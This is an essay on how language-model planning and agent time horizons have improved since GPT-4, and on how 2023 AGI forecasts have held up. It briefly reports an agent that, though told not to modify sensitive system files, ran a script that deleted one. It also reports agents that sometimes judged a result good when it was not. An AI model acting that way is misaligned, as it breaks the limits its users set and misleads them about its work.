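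The best-known negative results came from the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam et al., 2023) found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, averaged over several kinds of problem. On Blocksworld alone, GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 problems with three to five blocks. When the researchers gave the actions and objects in these problems misleading or random names, its success rate fell to between 0% and 9%, depending on the prompt.

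Valmeekam and colleagues divided planning into knowing which actions are possible and what they do, and ordering those actions so that none spoils what another needs. They thought language models contained a great deal of information about actions but were very bad at ordering them, partly because the models couldn't search through combinations. Readers can miss this weakness in a wedding plan because they forgive a vague order of steps. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems raised its success rate only to about 20%. The group recommended using language models to suggest plans and conventional software to check or repair them.

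Prompting later produced much better results. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, put examples of searches in the prompt, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions, and had the model restate the current situation at intervals. They report that this beat the human success rate of about 78% on Blocksworld without any outside checker. On a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, prompts with search examples reached 71%, compared with 9% for ordinary chains of thought. Examples that wandered almost at random before reaching the solution did nearly as well, at 70%. The examples apparently helped more by showing that the model could try something and go back than by showing what was worth trying.

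RL made such prompts less necessary. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave the early version of o1 the same 600 Blocksworld problems. It solved 97.8%, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model in their comparison. o1 solved 52.8% when the names were disguised and 37.3% when they were completely random, whereas GPT-4 had solved at most 9% of the disguised problems in the 2023 tests. The group's follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found a similar pattern on delivery problems, with 94% solved under ordinary names and 52% under disguised ones.

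o1 also showed serious weaknesses in the same experiments. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible, it recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with less than $2 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 ordinary problems in about a quarter of a second each.

### Rivals to conventional planners

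By 2026, language models could compete with the best planning programs on much harder problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, so they couldn't write a planning program and run it. The team later added Gemini 3.1 Pro to the comparison.

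| Model or planning program | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues attribute the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, both released in 2025, mainly to GPT-5's training for reasoning, though the two models differ in other ways.

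Because the names were disguised, the models can't have achieved these results merely by connecting words like "block" and "stack" with familiar text. Memory could still have helped, since Gemini's chain of thought shows that it often recognised a disguised problem from its structure. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. But it never recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, and on those it solved 134 disguised problems, compared with 141 under ordinary names.

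Gemini may still have learned general strategies for such problems from its training data. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and built the new stacks from scratch. This works because any valid plan counts, but an agent that started again after every change to the dental website would waste weeks. Conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. They are also far cheaper to run, and they easily beat Gemini on some kinds of problem.

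A newer comparison, *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), tested GPT-5.2 and the conventional planner Fast Downward on 48 large Blocksworld problems. GPT-5.2 solved all 48, while Fast Downward solved 13 within its five-minute limit. The researchers chose these problems because they strain conventional planners, so the result shows how large a problem GPT-5.2 can handle but not which method is better overall.

These results refute the claim that language models can't put actions in a workable order. They provide little evidence about the other part of planning in the 2023 critique, because every problem comes with a complete list of actions and their effects. An agent working on the dental website, by contrast, would first have to find out that half the patients never book online.

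### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

An agent with a perfect plan can still fail to carry it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses a synthetic task to measure execution separately from planning, both in ordinary models and in models that reason before they answer. In such experiments, writing out its reasoning largely protected Qwen3 from the effects of its earlier mistakes. Training models to reason can therefore improve execution as well as planning.

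Other failures begin with a choice that looks good at the time. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by following links between facts. The researchers added links that looked best but led away from the answer. They compared an agent that chose the most promising link at each step with one that used a tree search similar to AlphaGo's.

| | Step by step | Tree search |
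|---|---|---|
| Fell into a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 17.8% |
| Recovered after its first mistake | 5.4% | 29.7% |

Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that choosing step by step can be arbitrarily bad. If an agent's scoring rule prefers action a to action b, someone can design an environment where a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward as large as they like. The agent will pick a, however well it scores the next step.

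The proof is correct, but it applies only to an agent whose scores ignore where actions lead. Training can teach a model to take later consequences into account, and a chain of thought can compare several possible futures, as in the chess experiments by Schultz and colleagues. The paper's own results on household tasks in a text-based world support this. An agent trained with RL to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for an agent with the full tree search. The experiments with traps used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which had no comparable training in reasoning.

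*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looked for the task length at which agents break down. The researchers lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by inserting steps or joining tasks together, then tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet three times at each length. Success usually held up or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and much later for database tasks.

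If every added subtask had the same independent chance of failure, success would fall fastest at the beginning. A late, sharp drop suggests another cause, such as the agent losing track of requirements when there are too many at once. In one kind of failure, an agent told not to modify sensitive system files later ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context.

The researchers also had a language model classify the causes of failure, and its classifications mostly matched a person's on the 40 runs they checked. Planning and memory problems accounted for many of the failures, from which the researchers conclude that stronger base models alone are unlikely to be enough. But they measured the drop in performance for only two models of about the same age, so they can't show whether it happens at the same point in newer models.

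### How many advances this was

All of this is one advance if we count only the training algorithm, because DeepSeek-R1 and KLong both learned by making several attempts, scoring them and reinforcing whatever did better than average. An engineer would count many more advances, including readable starting examples, rubrics for unfinished work, training on overlapping pieces and gradually longer time limits.

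Some of these steps depended on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues introduced RL only after the imitation stage because RL is unstable on very long tasks, and the imitation stage required runs from a capable agent. The many-innovations view predicts this kind of dependence. But the later steps adapted familiar techniques, and a small research team could combine several of them in one project. They look much more like Kokotajlo's tinkering than a series of major discoveries.

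The first step is harder to classify. Valmeekam and colleagues considered o1 a new kind of model, a "large reasoning model", and suspected that it worked somewhat like AlphaGo, with chains of thought as its moves. On that view, the 2023 critique was right about language models, and planning needed a new idea. DeepSeek's account makes the change look smaller, because R1-Zero was an ordinary pretrained network with adjusted weights and no external search. Prompting results from Sel and colleagues also suggest that some of the ability was already there. The evidence fits one important advance in training that made much better use of abilities gained in pretraining.

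### From short tasks to long ones

At first, success on short problems did not reliably predict success on longer ones. An early version of o1 solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems that needed 2 to 16 steps, but only 23.6% of a set that needed 20 to 40. Compounding errors can't explain a drop that large. If a model succeeds on 97.8% of plans of about nine steps and its errors merely compound, it should still succeed on about 93% of plans of thirty steps. The longer problems also had more blocks, and therefore more combinations to consider, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that a limit on o1's reasoning tokens held it back.

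Later models passed this limit, producing valid plans of more than 200 steps. Their developers haven't disclosed how long the training tasks were, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement carried over from short problems.

KLong gives more direct evidence. Before training on long runs, the model had trained on general knowledge, coding, mathematics and search, and it scored 38.6% on PaperBench while working for an average of an hour and a half. After learning to imitate a few thousand long runs, it worked for nearly nine hours and scored 55.9%. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a little training on long tasks can add a lot to a model trained mostly on short ones, though the model learned from a better agent's demonstrations rather than from its own attempts.

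KLong was then trained with RL on long tasks, and the gains carried over only weakly to other work. The RL stage added 6.7 points on PaperBench, but on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, KLong went only from 304 to 314 solved out of 500. It went from 7 to 8 out of 48 on a set of difficult command-line tasks, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on security tasks. Each of these three gains is small enough to be chance. Both versions compared had already been through the imitation stage, which may have taught the model the habits that transfer. Alternatively, RL may mainly have taught KLong how to reproduce papers.

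## How forecasts made since GPT-4 have fared

The forecasters of 2023 were trying to predict how fast agents in general would improve. Experiments on single models such as KLong can't show this, but METR's 50% time horizons, the lengths of task that agents complete half the time, cover the whole period since GPT-4.

### From minutes to at least sixteen hours

| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon |
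|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures date from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little high.

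The horizon grew about 270-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours, or eight doublings in three years. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it doubled about every five and a half months. Over the next year, up to Opus 4.6, the doubling time was a little over three months. METR's January figures put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the full series since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

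The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the same acceleration as a change from about threefold growth per year before 2024 to about tenfold per year afterward. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A laboratory can multiply a small RL budget much faster than its whole budget.

METR's current tasks are too short to show whether that slowdown has begun. If an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve fitted to its success rate falls to 50% only at task lengths beyond the data. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By August 2026, it had added no model to its tracker since Mythos Preview in May. It published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but didn't consider them robust.

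### Counting the changes since GPT-4

Developers keep many of their methods secret, so any list of what changed is incomplete. These are the main changes that outsiders can see, roughly in order:

| When | Change | Techniques involved |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Scaffolding | A loop of actions, to-do lists, tools, notes in files |
| During 2023 | Longer context windows | Windows of 100,000 tokens or more |
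| 2024 | Using a screen | Image input, control of mouse and keyboard |
| September 2024 | RL on chains of thought | Problems with checkable answers, comparing attempts at the same problem, readable starting examples, a second round of RL for general use |
| 2025 | RL on agent tasks | Tool calls within attempts, partial credit, training on pieces of long runs, gradually longer time limits |
| 2025–2026 | Managing long runs | Compaction, keeping private reasoning between actions, independent reviewers |

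Developers also pretrained larger models on better data throughout. The table contains 18 innovations if we count every technique, but one, RL on chains of thought, if we count only major new ways of training. Someone who doesn't count new combinations of known methods would say there were none.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a rough idea of how much of the progress depended on letting models work through a problem. It tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Models like GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and that horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019, which is an eightfold gain over three years. METR's horizon grew about 270-fold in three years, which leaves a factor of about 34 for written reasoning, tools and everything else an agent does. The two studies used different tasks,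 so the factor could easily be several times too high or too low.

One major innovation in three and a half years is close to Besiroglu's pace of one major capability every three years. But he also said in April 2025 that agents might still lack several such capabilities, including coherence over long stretches of work. Since then, the horizon has grown about tenfold without an obvious second breakthrough. If coherence on self-contained programming tasks was one of the missing capabilities, smaller improvements were enough to provide much of it.

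### Kokotajlo's six stages

Near the end of the 2023 debate that Habryka hosted, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage path to AGI. The three forecasters then gave the probability they would assign to AGI by 2027 after seeing each stage happen.

| Stage and date | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
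| 2. Mid-2024 | Further training makes it a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025 | A bigger model with better scaffolding plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025 | It keeps learning from its users' tasks, and millions treat it as a co-worker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026 | The next version does nearly all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
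| 6. Mid-2026 | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The forecasters agreed more than their percentages suggest, because they expected to learn similar amounts from the events up to stage 4 and differed mainly in their starting odds. Seeing all those events would multiply Kokotajlo's odds by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. They differed more on stage 5, which would roughly double the odds for Kokotajlo and Cotra but multiply Erdil's by more than 40, because he couldn't imagine an AI doing almost all of a laboratory's work before AGI. He added that he might hardly change his mind if the AI could do the research but not the laboratory's other work.

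In a 2026 follow-up comment, Kokotajlo wrote that the world was roughly at stage 4, a few months behind the scenario. He noted that an important gap remained because models still didn't truly learn continually; developers updated them about once a month with additional training. A reader doubted that users' tasks were an important source of the improvement, or that non-programmers were handing much of their work to agents. Kokotajlo conceded that one could argue for stage 3, but he thought the world was closer to stage 4.

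One reply proposed multiplying every wait in the scenario by 1.7. That would put stage 2 in the spring of 2025, when agents first drew wide attention, and stage 3 at the end of that year, when they became able to write code that their users no longer checked line by line. Stage 4 would be complete in late 2026, and stages 5 and 6 would follow in about September 2027 and mid-2028.

This is still compatible with Kokotajlo's actual forecast. He wrote the scenario to find out what would change people's minds, and he says his own prediction would have stretched it by one to two years. He expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence within a year of that. Events so far match the slower end of his range, but the two most demanding stages are still to come.

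The forecasters also can't simply be judged by their probabilities for stage 4. Erdil said in 2026 that he could no longer remember what he had taken stage 4 to mean, and that he didn't put the chance of superintelligent AGI in the next few years at 30%. He had warned during the debate that the stages were too vague to judge later, and he counted that as a correct prediction.

### Erdil's median world

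Erdil also described the future he considered most typical, and two of its milestones arrived much earlier than he forecast. He thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, within five years. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, less than two years after his forecast. He expected individual laboratories to earn around $30 billion a year by 2033. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year.

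He also expected the systems of the early 2030s to be valuable but unable to replace people in most jobs, which can't be tested for several years. Among the defects he expected to last until then were poor debugging and weak judgement about research. Agents have already become much better at debugging, but their judgement about research remains weak.

In 2026 Erdil said that progress had been faster than in about 75 to 80 percent of the futures he had imagined in late 2023. A well-calibrated forecaster should see progress at least that fast about a quarter of the time, so this result alone doesn't show that he forecast badly. But he also said that his median predictions had consistently been too slow because he was hedging against an obstacle to scaling. The hedge made his forecasts for the first three years worse, though it could still turn out to be justified if there is an obstacle that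 affects only messy projects lasting months.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also agreed on a practical test. Kokotajlo is a philosopher with many ideas for machine-learning experiments, but he doesn't program. They asked when AI could write and debug the code for most of these experiments, leaving him only to design them and interpret the results. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, by around the end of 2027. Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15 years.

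Agents already seemed close in early 2026. Redwood Research describes an attempt to automate AI safety experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents could complete fairly straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their biggest obstacle was judgement. They made poor choices and sometimes thought a result was good when it wasn't. The researcher who ran them had written special scaffolding and could recognise such mistakes, whereas Kokotajlo would have to notice them with little help from the code. Despite these limitations, 15 years now looks much too long.

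Kokotajlo is also very unlikely to have to concede to Newman that memory and exploratory work made no significant progress by late 2027. The Salesforce agent's ten-day research project, which continued despite dozens of memory losses, is progress on both.

### Two surprises for Cotra

Around the time of the debate, Cotra invited researchers to build benchmarks for agents, and her organisation funded several. Most of the tasks took experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected agents to be about halfway to mastering them by the end of 2024, and to master them in 2026. At the halfway point, she thought they would be reliable at moderately difficult half-hour tasks but struggle with those that took more than an hour.

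In early 2025 she wrote that agents had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected. They could already do self-contained programming tasks that took experts several hours, and she thought they would saturate the benchmarks within months. This was the main reason she moved her AGI forecasts earlier.

METR's figures suggest that her original forecast was better than she thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, close to what she had expected a few months earlier. Someone who replied to her made a similar point about Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. In a government evaluation of o1, the models tested failed all ten attempts at almost every challenge that had taken people more than 40 minutes. But those times probably came from the fastest expert teams, and an ordinary professional might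 have needed hours.

Cotra was also surprised by how little use she got from agents herself. Before agents could do hour-long programming tasks, she had expected a product she could rely on to book flights, reserve restaurants and buy simple goods. No such product had appeared. She said she would have agreed with Kokotajlo's dates if both the assistants and the fast benchmark progress had arrived.

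Kokotajlo thought the missing assistants were much weaker evidence. He expected widely useful ones only a year or two before superintelligence, because a company that had a good assistant could soon build a version that sped up the company's own research. The difference between programming and errands is also partly a matter of risk, since an agent can run and fix its code repeatedly, while booking the wrong flight spends somebody's money.

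### Long tasks, but with help

METR initially estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80% success. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier, the 50% horizon had grown more than tenfold, but the 80% horizon only about threefold. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends overall, so the gap may be partly noise or the result of a few unusually hard short tasks. Still, a client who needed an 80% success rate could have relied on this agent only for tasks of about an hour.

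People still help agents with many of the tasks they complete. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully (*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). So Stage 5 of Kokotajlo's scenario, due in early 2026, hadn't arrived at OpenAI by then.

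The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He reads OpenAI's data as showing that the real research tasks its agents could complete without help got no longer in 2026. The data come from one company, and researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide progress. But if he is right, the agents got much better at benchmark tasks without becoming more independent at the work that matters most to their developer.

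How long a task agents can manage depends heavily on whether they can check their own work. In a post, Redwood Research put their 50% horizon as of March 2026 at somewhere between a month and several years on easily checked programming that needs few new ideas. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, while the post's author had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, their horizon seemed to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. At these ratios, an agent with a METR horizon of 12 hours would manage four to six hours of a company's ordinary work and about 240 hours, or six working weeks, of easily checked programming.

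The horizon is long because an agent can write tests and keep changing its program until it passes them, so it can recover from most mistakes. In two very large software projects, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though they needed reminders to keep going and to clean up their code. On a research task to improve an already well-optimised system, similar agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

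Redwood's author thinks this kind of judgement improves substantially more slowly than the general ability to act, perhaps because it depends more on pretraining. That would help explain why forecasts since 2023 have often been too cautious about programming ability and too bold about everything else. For example, Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability of this at around 6%, and the deadline is now only months away.

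### Whether a smooth trend favours one view

METR found that exponential growth fits its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, and it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. Innovations can produce growth this regular, so the trend doesn't rule out the need for a breakthrough.

Suppose innovations arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and each multiplies the horizon immediately. Eight doublings in three years could come from an average of four innovations worth two doublings each, or an average of 32 worth a quarter of a doubling each. The actual number of innovations typically differs from the average by about the square root of the average, so the total gain would be about 8 doublings, give or take 4 if the innovations are large and 1.4 if they are small. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon would therefore rise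 in a fairly straight line with many small innovations and in steps with a few large ones.

A known method that receives steadily more computing power would also produce a straight line. So would a single breakthrough whose benefits arrive gradually, as happened when laboratories spent two years scaling up reinforcement learning. A smooth trend is therefore evidence against a few breakthroughs with sudden effects, but it doesn't help decide between the existing-methods view and the many-innovations view. The acceleration after 2024 is more informative. It fits the arrival of one important training method, though larger budgets and better scaffolding may have contributed.

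Extending the trend has at least predicted progress better than most intuitions have. In early 2025, a commenter on the debate noted that the horizon was about 40 minutes and had been doubling roughly every 200 days. At that rate, reaching an eight-hour working day would have taken two years, but it took about one.

Agents' horizons could grow faster than exponentially without any new idea. An agent that repaired nearly all its mistakes could keep working almost indefinitely, so each doubling of its horizon would be easier than the last. Redwood Research thinks this faster growth has already begun on programming tasks that are easy to check. The same pattern on messy work would be strong evidence for the existing-methods view.

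The trend on METR's tasks can't show whether agents lack an ability that those tasks don't require. None of them requires an agent to spend three months at a dental practice and become better at running it. The time horizon on self-contained programming tasks could pass a thousand hours, and Patel could still be right that agents need continual learning to do most jobs.

### Results that would separate the views

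All three views are compatible with rapid progress on programming tasks that a computer can check, but they differ more about other kinds of work. Few forecasters have made a prediction about every kind, so the table shows what each view most naturally implies.

| | Existing methods | Few breakthroughs | Many innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of weeks and months | Messy projects follow checkable ones after a few years of engineering | Messy projects stall until a new idea arrives, then improve quickly | Each advance extends the limit a little and exposes another obstacle |
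| Reliability | The 80% horizon rises along with the 50% horizon as training covers more situations | Reliability on messy work jumps after the breakthrough | Different kinds of failure disappear one at a time, over many years |
| Unfamiliar work | Improves steadily with more varied training | Stays poor until models generalise in a new way | Improves in one field after another, with little transfer |
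| Learning on the job | Notes and longer contexts are nearly enough | Poor until models can safely keep changing their weights | The first methods help a little and need a long series of additions |

The most direct test of the existing-methods view would be to give an agent with fixed weights a job for six months, with notes, a long context and whatever scaffolding helps. Researchers could compare its improvement with a new hire's. They should also test a fresh copy of the model with the same notes, to see how much of what the agent learned is in them. If the agent improved as much as the person, continual learning through changes to the weights would be unnecessary for that job. That result would support Amodei's suggestion that such learning may be unnecessary, and Patel would have to give up his main argument.

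The other half of Kokotajlo's argument, that a little training on long tasks is enough, could be tested on long projects without automatic checks. A laboratory could train agents mostly on tasks that take a few hours, then have them run three-month projects for small businesses. People who don't know who did the work would judge the results, including, for a clinic, whether patients missed fewer appointments. Success at most of these projects would be hard to explain if something fundamental were missing. Failure would be less conclusive, because Kokotajlo could reasonably ask for more varied training before giving up the claim.

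GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games, is some evidence on transfer. Erdil said that quick mastery of a new kind of game would change his mind, and this result is a step towards that. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much Astra practised on similar games, and the games are far simpler than a workplace. A cleaner test would exclude whole kinds of game from the training data, and then do the same with office work.

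To tell whether long-term planning needs a few breakthroughs or many innovations, forecasters would have to wait for a breakthrough and see what happened next. They would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a breakthrough. For example, they could count lasting changes to the weights during a job, but not longer contexts or better notes. If agents whose weights changed this way soon ran year-long projects in many fields, Hassabis's guess of one or two big innovations would look right. But the agents might remember the dental practice's rules perfectly and still draw the wrong lessons from three months of noisy appointment records. If fixing that exposed another defect, and fixing the second exposed a third, the view that many innovations are needed would become much more likely.
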